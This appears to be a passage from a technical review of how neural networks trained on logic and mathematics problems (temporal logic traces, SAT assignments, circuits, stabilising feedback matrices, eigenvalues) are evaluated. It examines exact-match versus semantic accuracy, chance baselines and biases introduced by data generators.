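- *a* until (*b* and not *c*)

A correct answer visits the three combinations of *b* and *c* one after another and keeps *a* true until the last. The network's answer had *a* true and *b* false at step 1, *b* and *c* true at step 2, and anything afterwards. That leaves *c* unspecified at step 1, so the second condition may not hold. It also leaves *a* unspecified at step 2, so *a* may become false too early for the third. In the published version, the network failed on a formula with four overlapping "until" conditions. Hahn and colleagues note that formulas like these are the reason LTL is PSPACE-hard. Still, the method for two conditions extends directly to three or four, and the network did not extend it. A few examples cannot give a failure rate, but they show a limit on what the network had learned about "until".

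### A habit planted on purpose

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, ran an experiment that the reply about different distributions does not cover. They took the random-formula data and renamed the propositions in every training pair so that the names always first appear in the same order in the answer. For example, if an answer mentioned *b* before *a*, they swapped the two letters throughout the formula and the answer. The renaming preserves each formula's structure and logic and adds only a regular order of names, which a network can learn to rely on.

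| Network | Training data | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Original, 800,000 pairs | 83.2% | 98.2% | 15.0 points | 89% |
| Ordinary transformer | Original, 80,000 pairs | 63.6% | 87.5% | 23.9 points | 66% |
| Ordinary transformer | Renamed | 12.1% | 34.1% | 22.0 points | 25% |
| Symbol-invariant transformer | Renamed | 79.7% | 98.2% | 18.6 points | 91% |

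Renaming cut the ordinary transformer's semantic accuracy by about two thirds but widened its gap by seven points. Cutting the training data to a tenth also lowered *S* and widened the gap. In both cases, the network with the larger gap had learned less.

Işık and Li's symbol-invariant transformer runs a parallel copy of its computation for each proposition, with the same weights in every copy, so swapping two names in the formula swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else. After training on the renamed data, this network was correct on 98.2% of the test formulas. The renamed pairs therefore still contained enough information to learn how to solve such formulas, but the ordinary transformer had learned something that depended on the names.

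Işık and Li also measure this dependence directly. They give the network all 120 versions of a formula that can be made by exchanging the names of five propositions, undo the renaming in its answers and count how many different answers remain. The score is 100% if only one remains and 0% if all 120 differ. The ordinary transformer trained on the original data scored 91.8% on formulas with five propositions, equivalent to about 11 different answers per formula. After training on renamed data it scored 40.9%, or about 71 different answers. The score measures consistency rather than correctness. Several different answers to one formula can all be correct, so the score can show sensitivity to names even in a network whose *S* is close to 100%.

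#### How much of the match rate is imitation

Işık and Li also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, as a baseline for the ordinary transformer's *E* of 83%. They gave it the same kind of formula, with four worked examples in the prompt. Its answers were correct on 86.8% of the formulas and matched the reference on 35.9%.

Of GPT-5.2's correct answers, 41% matched the recorded answer (35.9 divided by 86.8), compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer trained on the original data. Spot's answers are therefore often the ones another solver would give, but the trained network's correct answers match them about twice as often as GPT-5.2's do. Much of the difference probably comes from patterns the network learned from the training pairs. The worked examples may have shown GPT-5.2 some of spot's style, in which case the comparison understates how much the network imitates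 spot. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the 86.8% doesn't indicate what current language models can do.

These results suggest that the transformers learned a good deal of the logic as well as patterns specific to the generator. When their answers on familiar formulas differed from the reference, about nine in ten were still correct. Their answers also matched spot's far more often than an outside solver's do.

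### When the checker runs out of time

A slow checker can also distort semantic accuracy, as Omar's timed formulas show. To make data with long time windows, he multiplied all the times in a formula and in its recorded answer by the same number, which keeps the answer correct. With windows of up to 120 time units, a network trained on random timed formulas had an *E* of 74.8% and an *S* of 98.5%. With windows of up to 100,000 units, a newly trained network had an *E* of 69.0% and an *S* of 85.7%.

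Some or all of this apparent loss of accuracy may be due to checker timeouts. On the long windows, the checker failed to finish within 30 seconds for 1,273 of the 10,000 test answers, and Omar counted all of them as wrong. If all 1,273 were correct, *S* would be 98.5%, the same as before. The true value of *S* is therefore between 85.7% and 98.5%, and *A* is between 54% and 95%. *E* is not affected because exact matches don't require the checker.

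In one of Omar's printed examples, the network's answer differs from the recorded one only in how it is written. The recorded answer contains two neighbouring stretches of time with the same condition, *b*, and the network merges them into one. The network's answer counts towards the gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy as a different correct solution, although it describes the same behaviour.

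### From sequences to circuits

In *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to write hardware circuits instead of single sequences. Given an LTL specification, the network must write a circuit that satisfies it for every possible series of inputs or, if no such circuit exists, a strategy for the environment that makes every circuit violate the specification. The data generator combines patterns from 346 benchmarks of an annual synthesis competition, and a classical tool named Strix supplies one solution to each specification. The training set contained 200,000 pairs of specifications and solutions.

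With one attempt per specification, *E* was 31.0% and *S* was 53.1%, so *A* was 32%. Schmitt and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier finding that transformers generalise to the semantics of the logic. When the network's answer differed from Strix's, it was wrong about two times in three, compared with about one time in ten for the networks that wrote sequences. But a random string of circuit code would almost never satisfy a specification, so an *A* of 32% is less likely to come from luck here than on formulas that many simple sequences satisfy.

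*E* and *S* also rank the two halves of the test set differently. On specifications that a circuit can meet, *E* was 39.0% and *S* was 50.8%. On those that no circuit can meet, *E* was 23.0% and *S* was 55.4%. The network was slightly better on the second half, although exact matches alone would suggest it was much weaker there.

A beam of 16 candidates raised *E* to 45.8% and *S* to 78.7%, since only one candidate has to match or be correct. On average, 4.6 of the 16 were correct. The same beam solved 67.6% of the 145 competition benchmarks that met the size limits, and 31.1% of the specifications on which Strix had timed out. On smart-home specifications, which contributed no patterns to the training data, it solved 47.6% of those within the size limits and 11.1% of the full set. Schmitt and colleagues later reported an average of 40.0% on the size-limited smart-home set across five training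 runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the score from a single run on that set is not very reliable.

*Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) reversed the task, using the random-formula data of Hahn and colleagues to train networks that read a sequence and write a formula that it satisfies. Three kinds of network wrote correct formulas 94% to 98% of the time on average, but hardly ever the recorded formula. The gap between their *S* and *E* is therefore close to the maximum, but it is weak evidence by itself. Every sequence satisfies the formula "true", so a solver that always wrote "true" would have an *S* of 100% and an *E* near zero. An evaluation of the reversed task therefore has to measure how much the formulas rule out as well as whether they are correct.

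### Two definitions of semantic accuracy

The narrower use of "semantic accuracy" comes from the 2020 version by Hahn and colleagues, where it means only the difference between the share of correct answers and the share of exact matches. That version calls the share of correct answers "total accuracy". The published version prints the same results for the 14 random-formula networks under new headings, with the "Correct" column renamed "semantic accuracy". The best of these networks therefore has a semantic accuracy of 14.7% by the 2020 definition and 98.5% in the published version.

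In their paper on circuits, Schmitt and colleagues define semantic accuracy as the share of all answers that are correct, whether or not they match the reference answer. Omar defines it as the share that are correct but do not match, yet one of his tables gives totals under that name while others give the narrower figure. A network listed at 23.72% under the narrower definition was better than one listed at 95.97% in the table of totals, because its own total was 98.53%.

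### Training with a check instead of a recorded answer

In *Learning to Check LTL Satisfiability and to Generate Traces*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2024) build a neural version of the checker instead of training a network to reproduce recorded answers. Their system, VSCNet, decides whether a formula has a satisfying sequence and, if so, generates one. Because the neural checker is differentiable, training can compute how a small change to the proposed sequence would bring it closer to satisfying the formula. Training can therefore reward a correct sequence even if no generator recorded it.

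Luo and colleagues report that VSCNet improves semantic accuracy by up to 41.68% on average over the best earlier neural networks for writing sequences. On large data sets, it also ran on average 186 times as fast as nuXmv and 3,541 times as fast as Aalta, two classical tools.

The code release titled *Learning to SAT-verifiably Check LTL Satisfiability via Differentiable Trace Checking* (2024) includes a test run of VSCNet on random formulas with sizes from 100 to just under 200. Of 10,000 formulas that have a satisfying sequence, VSCNet recognised 9,939 as satisfiable, but only 9,298 of its sequences passed the check. It therefore gave the right verdict without a valid sequence for at least 641 formulas.

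*ITG* reports that existing neural approaches fail as formulas grow. It proposes a loop in which ChatGPT writes a sequence and a checker outside the network tests it.

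## Case: truth assignments for propositional formulas

Hahn and colleagues ran the same comparison on propositional logic, which has no time steps. An answer is a partial assignment that must make the formula true whatever values the omitted variables take. With only five variables, one can count the correct answers to a formula exactly, which makes this a good case for measuring chance level.

### Similar exact-match scores, very different solvers

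Hahn and colleagues trained separate networks on three kinds of formula, and tested one of the networks on longer formulas as well.

| Test formulas | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five variables, size up to 35 | 58.1% | 96.5% | 38.4 points | 92% |
| Five variables, size 35 to 50 (same network) | 35.8% | 86.1% | 50.3 points | 78% |
| Ten variables, size up to 60, no "exclusive or" or "if and only if" | 57.4% | 99.2% | 41.8 points | 98% |
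| Conjunctive normal form | 56.6% | 65.1% | 8.5 points | 20% |

A formula in conjunctive normal form is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", and an assignment has to satisfy every clause.

The three networks have almost the same exact-match accuracy on their own kind of formula, between 56.6% and 58.1%, but one is wrong on fewer than 1% of its test formulas and another on 35%. Hahn (2021), in *Logical and Deep Learning Methods for Temporal Reasoning*, describes the gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy for the conjunctive normal form network as slightly lower than in the temporal logic experiments, and adds that the network still deviates from the generator. However, when this network's answer differed from the reference, it was wrong four times in five.

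Formulas in conjunctive normal form often have few solutions. A random assignment satisfies a clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 20 such clauses about 7% of the time and 50 of them about 0.1% of the time. An *A* of 20% could be far above chance on such formulas. Having few solutions would also explain why 87% of this network's correct answers match the reference, compared with 60% for the network trained on random five-variable formulas.

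### How often a blind answer is correct

Hahn and colleagues give no chance level for any of these data sets. They print three random examples from the five-variable training set, which are short enough that the correct assignments can be counted by hand. The simplest is "*c* or *e* or (not *a* if and only if not *b*)". It is false only when *c* and *e* are both false and *a* and *b* differ, which happens in 4 of the 32 complete assignments, so the other 28 are correct.

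If an answer may also omit variables, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible answers. The counts for the three formulas are as follows.

| Recorded answer | Correct complete assignments (of 32) | Correct answers of any length (of 242) |
|---|---|---|
| *c* true | 28 (88%) | 159 (66%) |
| *d* and *e* true | 20 (63%) | 81 (33%) |
| *c* and *d* true; *a*, *b* and *e* false | 10 (31%) | 26 (11%) |

A correct answer stays correct when it assigns a value to one more variable, so a solver that guesses blindly does best by always assigning all five. A constant answer can do even better. Setting *a* and *b* to true and *d* and *e* to false satisfies all three formulas, although that answer was chosen after looking at them.

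Langedijk and colleagues measured the same quantities over the validation set. On average, 50% of complete assignments and 29% of partial ones are correct. Two thirds of the formulas are true under at least 40% of complete assignments. About a quarter of the formulas have "or" as their main operator, and a solver can satisfy these by making only one side true.

The 50% figure also implies a minimum accuracy for the best constant solver, meaning one that gives the same complete assignment for every formula. If the average formula accepts half of the 32 complete assignments, then the 32 possible constant solvers are correct half the time on average, so at least one of them is correct at least half the time.

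Blind guessing would therefore achieve an *S* of at least 50%, but the network's 96.5% is still a strong result. The network's *A* of 92% is harder to judge, because its answers probably differ from the reference most often on formulas with many correct answers, where guessing also works best.

Langedijk and colleagues found similar rates of correct assignments for formulas up to size 50, so longer formulas are not harder to guess. The fall in *S* from 96.5% to 86.1% therefore comes from the network's difficulty with long inputs, not from a shortage of correct answers.

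The ten-variable result of 99.2% has no measured baseline. Hahn and colleagues conclude from it that "exclusive or" and "if and only if" contribute heavily to the difficulty of the task. That is plausible, but formulas without those two operators also allow a simple strategy. In a formula made only of "and", "or" and "not", making an occurrence of a variable true helps if it sits under an even number of "not"s, and making it false helps if the number is odd. If every variable occurs once, giving each one its helpful value always makes the formula true. If variables repeat, giving each one the value that helps at most of its occurrences will often work. "Exclusive or" breaks the strategy, because whether a change on one side helps depends on the other side. There is no evidence that the network used this strategy, but a solver that did would be a much better baseline than random guessing.

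### A replication

Langedijk and colleagues retrained the five-variable network on a rearranged version of the data and got an *E* of 56.3% and an *S* of 94.1%, which makes *A* 86%. They also tried two replacements for the part of the network that reads the formula. A graph network, which connects each operator directly to its parts, got an *E* of 50.5% and an *S* of 87.0%. An LSTM, which reads one token at a time, got 50.3% and 89.7%.

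The transformer scored almost the same on its training formulas, with an *E* of 58.0% and an *S* of 93.8%. A network that had memorised its training pairs would have matched far more than 58% of the recorded answers.

Networks of the same design trained from different random starting points gave the same answer to about 83% of formulas. They agreed with each other much more often than with the reference answers. This is expected if each network writes the answer that the generator records most often for similar formulas.

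To make the rearranged data, Langedijk and colleagues swapped the two sides of randomly chosen operators and kept the old reference solutions, which remain correct. The SAT solver that produced those solutions would give a different answer to about half of the rearranged formulas. A network with an *E* of 56% therefore predicted the recorded answers at least about as well as the solver would have. This suggests that the network had not learned the solver's sensitivity to the order of a formula's parts.

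### Mirrored formulas

They rearranged the data because the original generator makes lopsided formulas, with an average of 2.7 tokens to the left of an operator and 5.5 to the right. The imbalance isn't logically necessary. All the binary operators in the data are symmetric ("*a* and *b*" means the same as "*b* and *a*"), so swapping the two sides of every binary operator gives a mirrored formula with the same solutions and the same chance level.

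| Training data | *S*, original formulas | *S*, mirrored formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Original, standard positions | 94.5% | 56.6% |
| Original, tree positions | 93.7% | 68.5% |
| Balanced, standard positions | 94.5% | 94.6% |

The first network scores 56.6% on mirrored formulas, barely above the 50% expected from blind guessing. On ordinary test formulas, it looks as good as the network trained on balanced data because those formulas also lean to the right. This is a problem artefact, and the large gap between *E* and *S* on the original test set did not reveal it.

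The artefact also inflates the scores on longer formulas, which are lopsided in the same direction. With standard positions, a network trained on the original data solved 73.7% of them, while one trained on balanced data solved 67.9%, even though the second had learned to handle formulas of either shape.

#### Learning "not" one operator at a time

A network trained on balanced data may still not learn each operator as a separate rule. Langedijk and colleagues removed one combination of operators from the training formulas, then tested whether the network could work out that combination from its parts. To remove "not" applied to "or", for example, they rewrote "not (*a* or *b*)" as "not *a* and not *b*". The rewritten formula has the same solutions, so they could keep the recorded answers and the size of the training set unchanged.

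The test formulas were short and built from templates, so that a network could seldom avoid the missing combination by solving some other part of the formula. Networks trained on all combinations solved at least 97.5% of the test formulas. A random partial assignment would be correct on 26%.

| Combination missing from training | *S* on formulas with it, standard positions | *S*, tree positions |
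|---|---|---|
| "Not" before "or" | 18% | 15% |
| "Not" before "and" | 35% | 69% |
| "Not" before "exclusive or" | 25% | 59% |

Scores did not change on formulas without the missing combination. Networks also performed well when the missing combination was "not" before the variable *b*, since their training data included "not" before the four other variables.

A score of 18% is below chance because the errors are systematic. For "not (*a* or *b*)", the network with tree positions answered *a* true and *b* false, which would satisfy "*a* or *b*". Langedijk and colleagues deleted the "not" from such formulas and compared the answers. The network with standard positions often solved the negated formula as if the "not" were missing. In 49% to 64% of cases, depending on the operator, its answer was the same for both formulas and wrong for the negated one.

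This result suggests that the original network may reach its high *S* by learning "not or", "not and" and "not exclusive or" separately, since random formulas contain many examples of each. Testing on formulas from the same generator cannot distinguish this from learning a general rule for negation. The result does not mean that the original network ignores "not", because the networks in this experiment were trained on deliberately incomplete data.

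### A printed answer that fails

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the network's independence from the SAT solver with a longer formula, for which the network answered simply *e* = false. They call this a correct and very small solution. Writing "xor" for "exclusive or" and "iff" for "if and only if", the printed formula is true if at least one of three parts is true:

- not *b*
- *e* iff (*b* or *c* or not *d*)
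- (*c* and (*b* xor (*a* xor not *d*))) xor ((not *c* iff *d*) and (*a* iff (*b* xor (*b* xor *e*))))

Now let *a*, *b* and *d* be true and *c* and *e* false. Then "not *b*" is false. The second part is also false because its two sides differ: "*b* or *c* or not *d*" is true, since *b* is true, but *e* is false. In the last part, the left side of the middle "xor" is false because *c* is false. On the right side, "not *c* iff *d*" is true, but "*b* xor (*b* xor *e*)" always equals *e*, which is false while *a* is true, so the right side is false too. Since both sides of the middle "xor" are false, the last part is false, and so is the whole formula.

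With *e* = false, the formula is true for only 12 of the 16 ways to fill in the other variables, so the answer is wrong by Hahn and colleagues' definition for partial assignments. Either *e* = true or *b* = false would have been correct.

A misprint is one possible explanation. The recorded answer, *a* and *c* true and *d* false, slightly supports it. The answer satisfies the printed formula, but the generator is supposed to record a minimal set of values, and *c* true and *d* false would be enough. An error in copying the formula could explain both oddities. Hahn's dissertation repeats the example unchanged.

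The other possibility is that the checker does not test every way of completing an answer. If it sets omitted variables to "false", for instance, then *b* is false, "not *b*" is true, and the checker accepts *e* = false. The documentation for *DeepLTL*, the official code release from reactive-systems, gives the commands for making the data and testing the networks but doesn't explain how the checker treats omitted variables, so the question remains open.

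Such rules can give very different results. The short formula "b or not (a and d)" has 26 possible partial answers, and a random guesser does as follows on it under three rules.

| Rule for omitted variables | Answers accepted (of 26) |
|---|---|
| The formula must be true for all their values | 19 (73%) |
| They count as false | 24 (92%) |
| The formula must be true for at least one choice of their values | 25 (96%) |

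A lenient checker therefore raises both *S* and the chance level without any change in the network. *E* stays the same, so the gap and *A* both grow.

Leniency probably doesn't explain much of the 96.5%, even if it played a role in this example. Langedijk and colleagues count an output as correct only if it is a valid partial assignment, and their network still scored 94.5% on formulas from the original generator. If their checker follows that definition, a strict rule lowers accuracy by two points at most, and some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

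### Why efficient generators avoid the hard problems

The generator for all the formulas so far ran a SAT solver on each one. On large, hard formulas this is too slow to produce millions of examples, so researchers use faster methods, such as altering solved problems in ways that preserve the answer. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that, unless NP = coNP, any polynomial-time generator of labeled examples for an NP-hard problem samples from an easier subproblem.

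The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula can be made true. It applies to generators that produce both yes and no instances with correct labels. A generator is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if it has some chance of producing every instance of a given length. No generator for an NP-hard problem can be both efficient and complete unless NP = coNP.

NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For satisfiability, a satisfying assignment serves as this proof. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that no proof system provides short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. NP ≠ coNP would also imply P ≠ NP, but the converse is not known.

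The proof uses the generator's random choices. Suppose an efficient generator outputs a formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the random bits it used can rerun it and check in polynomial time that it produces the same formula and label, so the bits are a short proof that the formula has no solution. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, they would all have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP.

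The same argument applies to the problems that an efficient generator does produce. Each has a short proof of its "yes" or "no" label, so deciding which label is correct for these problems is in both NP and coNP. Under the assumption, that task is not NP-hard. A network can therefore score perfectly on a test set from such a generator without being able to solve the original problem, and a larger test set from the same source would not reveal that it can't.

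How much easier the generated problems are depends on the generator. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which every efficient generator produces long inputs whose first bit almost always equals the label. They suspect, but don't prove, that many natural problems have milder versions of this defect.

The effect also appears in an experiment on database queries. Each network reads two queries and decides whether the results of one always include the results of the other, an NP-complete problem. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and a fast program turned each into 99 more by rewriting the queries in ways that preserve the label. After training on 15 million examples, the networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made by the same method.

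The networks did worse on the complete set of 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions, although a solver that always answered "no" would have scored above 90% there. They did worse still on 250,000 larger pairs that the theorem prover had labelled directly, about half of them "yes". Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit a property of the generation method.

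#### What the theorem means for a high *S*

The theorem does not cover the data of Hahn and colleagues because their generator calls a SAT solver, which has no polynomial limit on its running time. The proof also depends on unsatisfiable formulas, and their data contain only satisfiable ones. Langedijk and colleagues count this among the data set's shortcomings. In preliminary experiments, they added some unsatisfiable formulas, with a special token as the answer, and found no significant effect on performance.

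Satisfiability with five variables is easy, because a program can try all 32 assignments however long the formula is. NP-hardness concerns how the problem scales as the number of variables grows. The 96.5% is evidence about whether a network can learn what the operators mean, but not about whether it could compete with a SAT solver on formulas with hundreds of variables.

Yehuda and colleagues note that the theorem limits the data an efficient generator can supply and does not prove that networks cannot learn hard problems. They add that it does not apply to training methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning. Many practical uses require solving only an easier subproblem.

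A fast generator that makes only satisfiable formulas can avoid the theorem and still have a strong bias. Suppose it draws a formula and an assignment at random and keeps the pair whenever the assignment makes the formula true. This method needs no SAT solver and can produce every satisfiable formula, but it keeps a formula with probability proportional to its number of solutions. A formula with 28 solutions therefore appears 2.8 times as often as one with 10. If the two kinds were equally common at first, a blind guess would be right 59% of the time on the original mixture and 73% of the time on the generated one, so *S* would rise by 14 points for a solver that had learned nothing.

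## Case: feedback matrices that stabilise a control system

Control problems have numerical answers, and usually infinitely many are correct. In *Learning Advanced Mathematical Computations from Examples*, Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020) trained a transformer to take a system of equations and output a feedback matrix that stabilises it. A network rarely reproduces every digit of a long decimal, so they counted an output as a match if every number in it was within 10% of the recorded one. In this section, *E* is the share of outputs that match by this standard.

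### The task

A control system has state variables *x*, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and control variables *u*, such as the force of a motor. Its equations give how fast each state variable changes. At an equilibrium all these rates are zero, but if the equilibrium is unstable, a small push sends the system away from it. Feedback counters this by adjusting the controls in proportion to the deviation from equilibrium. The matrix *K* holds the proportions, with one row for each control and one column for each state variable.

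The generator samples random functions as equations and differentiates them at the equilibrium. This gives a matrix *A*, which describes how the rates respond to the state, and a matrix *B*, which describes how they respond to the controls. (This *A* is unrelated to the accuracy among non-matching answers, which appears below under its full name.) The generator keeps only controllable systems, which the controls can steer to any nearby state, and computes

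*K* = −*B*ᵀ (e^(−*Ah*) [∫₀ʰ e^(−*At*) *B* *B*ᵀ e^(−*A*ᵀ*t*) d*t*] e^(−*A*ᵀ*h*))⁻¹,

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix and *h* is a length of time.

With feedback, small deviations from equilibrium evolve according to the matrix *A* + *BK*. Its eigenvalues give the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of motion, and the deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The checker computes these eigenvalues for the network's *K* and does not use the recorded *K*. Charton and colleagues generated more than 50 million systems with three to six equations and one to three controls.

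### How much room a correct answer has

The system *x*′ = 1.5*x* + 0.5*u* has one state variable, *x*, and one control, *u*, where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x*. With *u* = *Kx*, it becomes *x*′ = (1.5 + 0.5*K*)*x*, so every *K* below −3 stabilises the system and is correct. The formula for the reference gives a single number for each *h*, about −35 for *h* = 0.5 and about −127 for *h* = 1.

A network that always answered −1,000 would pass on this system and on every other system *x*′ = *ax* + *bu* in which *b* is positive and *a* is less than 1,000 times *b*. If *b* is negative, the answer has to be a large positive number instead. A solver for one-variable systems therefore needs little more than the sign of *b*.

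Larger systems are less forgiving. Charton and colleagues work through an example with two equations and one control, where *A* has the rows (1.50, 0.46) and (−0.64, 0.36), *B* is (0.27, 0) and the recorded *K* is (−22.8, 44.0). With two equations, the system is stable exactly when the trace of *A* + *BK* is negative and its determinant is positive. For *K* = (*k*₁, *k*₂) this works out as

*k*₁ < −6.9 and *k*₂ > −4.8 − 0.56*k*₁.

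If *k*₁ is −22.8, any *k*₂ above about 8 is correct, but only values from 39.6 to 48.4 count as a match. The answer (−1,000, 1,000) is also correct, but (−1,000, 0) is not. *k*₁ and *k*₂ need the right signs and roughly the right ratio, but their size hardly matters once they are large enough.

### When a near match is wrong

In the logic cases, every exact match was correct because the recorded answer was correct. With a 10% tolerance, an answer can match the recorded one and still be wrong. Suppose the equations are *x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *u* and *x*₂′ = 1.1*x*₂ + *u*, and the recorded answer is *K* = (40, −44.1), which stabilises the system with both eigenvalues at −1. The answer (44, −44.1) is within 10% of it but leaves the system unstable. The two entries almost cancel, so a small percentage error in one of them is large compared with their sum.

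Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a transformer to invert 5 × 5 matrices. Its output was within 5% of the true inverse in 98.2% of cases. Multiplying a matrix by its inverse should give the identity matrix, but the product of the output and the original matrix was within 5% of the identity in only 89.0% of cases. The second score minus the first gives a gap of −9.2 points, and a negative gap is impossible with exact matching. Most of the failures involved matrices with a large condition number, a measure of how much a matrix can magnify small errors. The condition number averaged 15.8 for the matrices that the network inverted correctly and 640.5 for the others.

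For feedback matrices, the two published scores therefore give only a range for the accuracy among non-matching answers. That accuracy is lowest if every near match is correct, and highest if as few near matches are correct as the scores allow.

### Scores by system size

| Equations | Within 10% of reference (*E*) | Correct (*S*) | Gap | Accuracy among non-matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
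| 3 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 37.5 points | 75–100% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 77.4% | 68.1 points | 75–85% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 58.0% | 55.9 points | 57–59% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 41.5% | 41.1 points | 41–42% |
| All | 15.8% | 66.5% | 50.7 points | 60% or more |

With six equations, two in five of the network's matrices stabilise the system, although the network almost never comes close to the recorded matrix. Reproducing recorded answers cannot explain this success rate.

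*E* falls partly because *K* contains more numbers in larger systems, and all of them have to be within 10%. *K* has three numbers with three equations and one control, and between 6 and 18 with six equations. If errors in different numbers were independent, a 50% match rate on three numbers would mean 79% on each one and about 25% on six. The actual rate for six equations is 0.4%, so the network also became less precise on each number.

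*S* does not measure how well the feedback works. A system passes whether it returns to equilibrium in a second or over several hours, even if it needs an enormous control force. The score also covers only small deviations from equilibrium, because *A* and *B* describe the equations accurately only there.

### What a blind answer would score

Charton and colleagues call the 66.5% very surprising and write that "a mathematical property characterizing feedback matrices might have been learned". Their reading depends on the score for stabilising the system, but they give a chance level only for matching the reference, which they put below 0.0001%. The one-variable example shows that the chance levels for the two scores can be far apart.

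The simplest baseline is *K* = 0, which applies no feedback and passes whenever the system is already stable. It would probably score poorly on large systems, because Charton and colleagues report that stable systems become exponentially rare as the number of equations grows. Another baseline is the best fixed matrix for each shape of *K*. It could do better than expected, because the generator probably produces more positive than negative entries in *B*. The generator builds its functions from nine operations besides ordinary arithmetic, and seven of them (the exponential, logarithm, square root, sine, tangent, inverse sine and inverse tangent) increase at 0.5 and 0.9, the values it uses for the equilibrium. If most controls push in the same direction, a fixed matrix that pushes the opposite way will often help.

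A more demanding baseline would shuffle the network's own answers, so that each *K* goes to a different system with the same numbers of equations and controls. Shuffling keeps the typical signs and sizes of the network's outputs but removes their connection to the systems they were produced for. The network's 41.5% on six-equation systems would be weak evidence of learning if shuffled answers stabilised 35% of them, but strong evidence that the network adapts *K* to the equations if shuffled answers stabilised only 2%. The test requires running the checker again but no further training.

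Even a low shuffled score would not show what the network had learned. It might have learned the signs and proportions that *K* needs, as in the two-equation example, without learning anything like the formula. That would be a rule about feedback rather than a pattern specific to the generator, but it could fail where numbers have to cancel precisely.

### Tests for generator defects on other tasks

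Charton and colleagues did look for defects in their generators, but on yes-or-no questions about similar systems. They compared the transformer with fastText, a bag-of-words text classifier. FastText predicts the answer from the tokens that occur in a problem and from runs of up to five tokens, and does not use the problem's overall structure.

| Question | Chance | fastText | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
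| Is the equilibrium stable? | 50% | 60.6% | 96.4% |
| Is the system controllable? | 50% | 70.5% | 97.4% |
| Is it controllable, if the equations change over time? | 83% | 85.3% | 99.7% |

They argue that fastText would have found any trivial solution. The comparison rules out the crudest shortcuts, such as relying on an operator that appears mainly in unstable systems. However, it also shows that surface statistics alone account for 20 points on the second question, and fastText would miss a shortcut that depends on how distant parts of an equation fit together.

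They add that their generator samples problems directly from a distribution that includes all functions built from the chosen operations, which avoids the bias of starting from special solutions. But such a generator can still favour some problems over others, as the puzzle generators of Zhang and colleagues do.

For the stability question, they also built ten altered test sets. Changing the mix of operators, or the balance between variables and whole numbers, left accuracy between 95.3% and 96.1%, compared with 96.4% on the original distribution. Longer equations lowered it to 89.5%, and still longer ones to 79.3%. A network trained on systems of two to five equations was right on 78.7% of six-equation systems. These results are good evidence against a shortcut tied to particular operators. The changes are mild, though, since every test set comes from the same generator with different settings.

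Neither kind of test covers feedback matrices, even though this is the task where the network could most easily have produced correct answers for a poor reason.

Charton and colleagues conclude that their models most probably learn shortcuts without learning the theory behind the problems. The networks did no worse on questions that take a person more steps to solve. Supplying intermediate results during training, such as the matrix of derivatives for the stability question, did not help. Both findings suggest that the networks do not follow the textbook calculation. Neither finding shows that the shortcuts are artefacts of the data generator, because a shortcut can also rely on a real mathematical regularity.

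### What wrong answers preserve

Charton later examined the answers that fail the check for properties the network had learned. In one task, the network receives a symmetric matrix *M* and must predict its eigenvalues and a matrix *H* of eigenvectors. The columns of *H* should have length one and be perpendicular to each other. Reversing the sign of any column gives another correct answer, so he tests whether *H* turns *M* into a diagonal matrix of the predicted eigenvalues, to within 5%.

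In the 2022 study, the network passed this test on 92.0% of 5 × 5 matrices. The eigenvalues were within 1% of the true values in 99.9% of cases, and the rows and columns of *H* had lengths within 1% of one in 98.9%. A network for 6 × 6 matrices passed only 43% of the time, but it still met the eigenvalue condition in 99.6% of cases and the length condition in 93.1%. Nearly all the failures came from columns that were not quite perpendicular.

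Charton concludes that the networks had learned both properties, but the evidence is stronger for the eigenvalues than for the column lengths. Every recorded *H* has columns of length one, whatever *M* is, so a network could learn this as a feature of the output format. A solver that always wrote the identity matrix would score 100% on length without using the input. The eigenvalues differ for each matrix, so getting them right in 99.6% of cases, when more than half of the full answers are wrong, requires a computation on the input.

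The same method works when a problem has only one correct answer and therefore no gap to measure. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained networks on a function from the Collatz problem. Starting from an odd number *n*, the function replaces *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. From 7, the steps are 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13. In over 90% of failures, the network did the right arithmetic but repeated one of the two loops the wrong number of times. Charton and Narayanan conclude that these networks learn deep properties of the problem and do not rely on shortcuts. This conclusion is very different from the one in 2020, but it concerns another task and is based on a much closer analysis of errors.

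### The choice of training matrices

A network can compute eigenvalues almost perfectly for matrices from its training generator and fail on others. In *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021), the default generator fills a symmetric matrix with independent random numbers between −10 and 10. A network trained on these matrices computed the eigenvalues to within 2% for 100% of new matrices of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 7% when the spread of the numbers was 1.2 times as large, and to 12% when it was 0.3 times as large.

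Multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies its eigenvalues by the same constant, so a network that had learned this rule would have handled both the larger and the smaller matrices. Unfamiliar numbers in the input may explain some of the failure on the larger matrices, but they are a poor explanation for the failure on the smaller ones, whose entries all lie within the original range.

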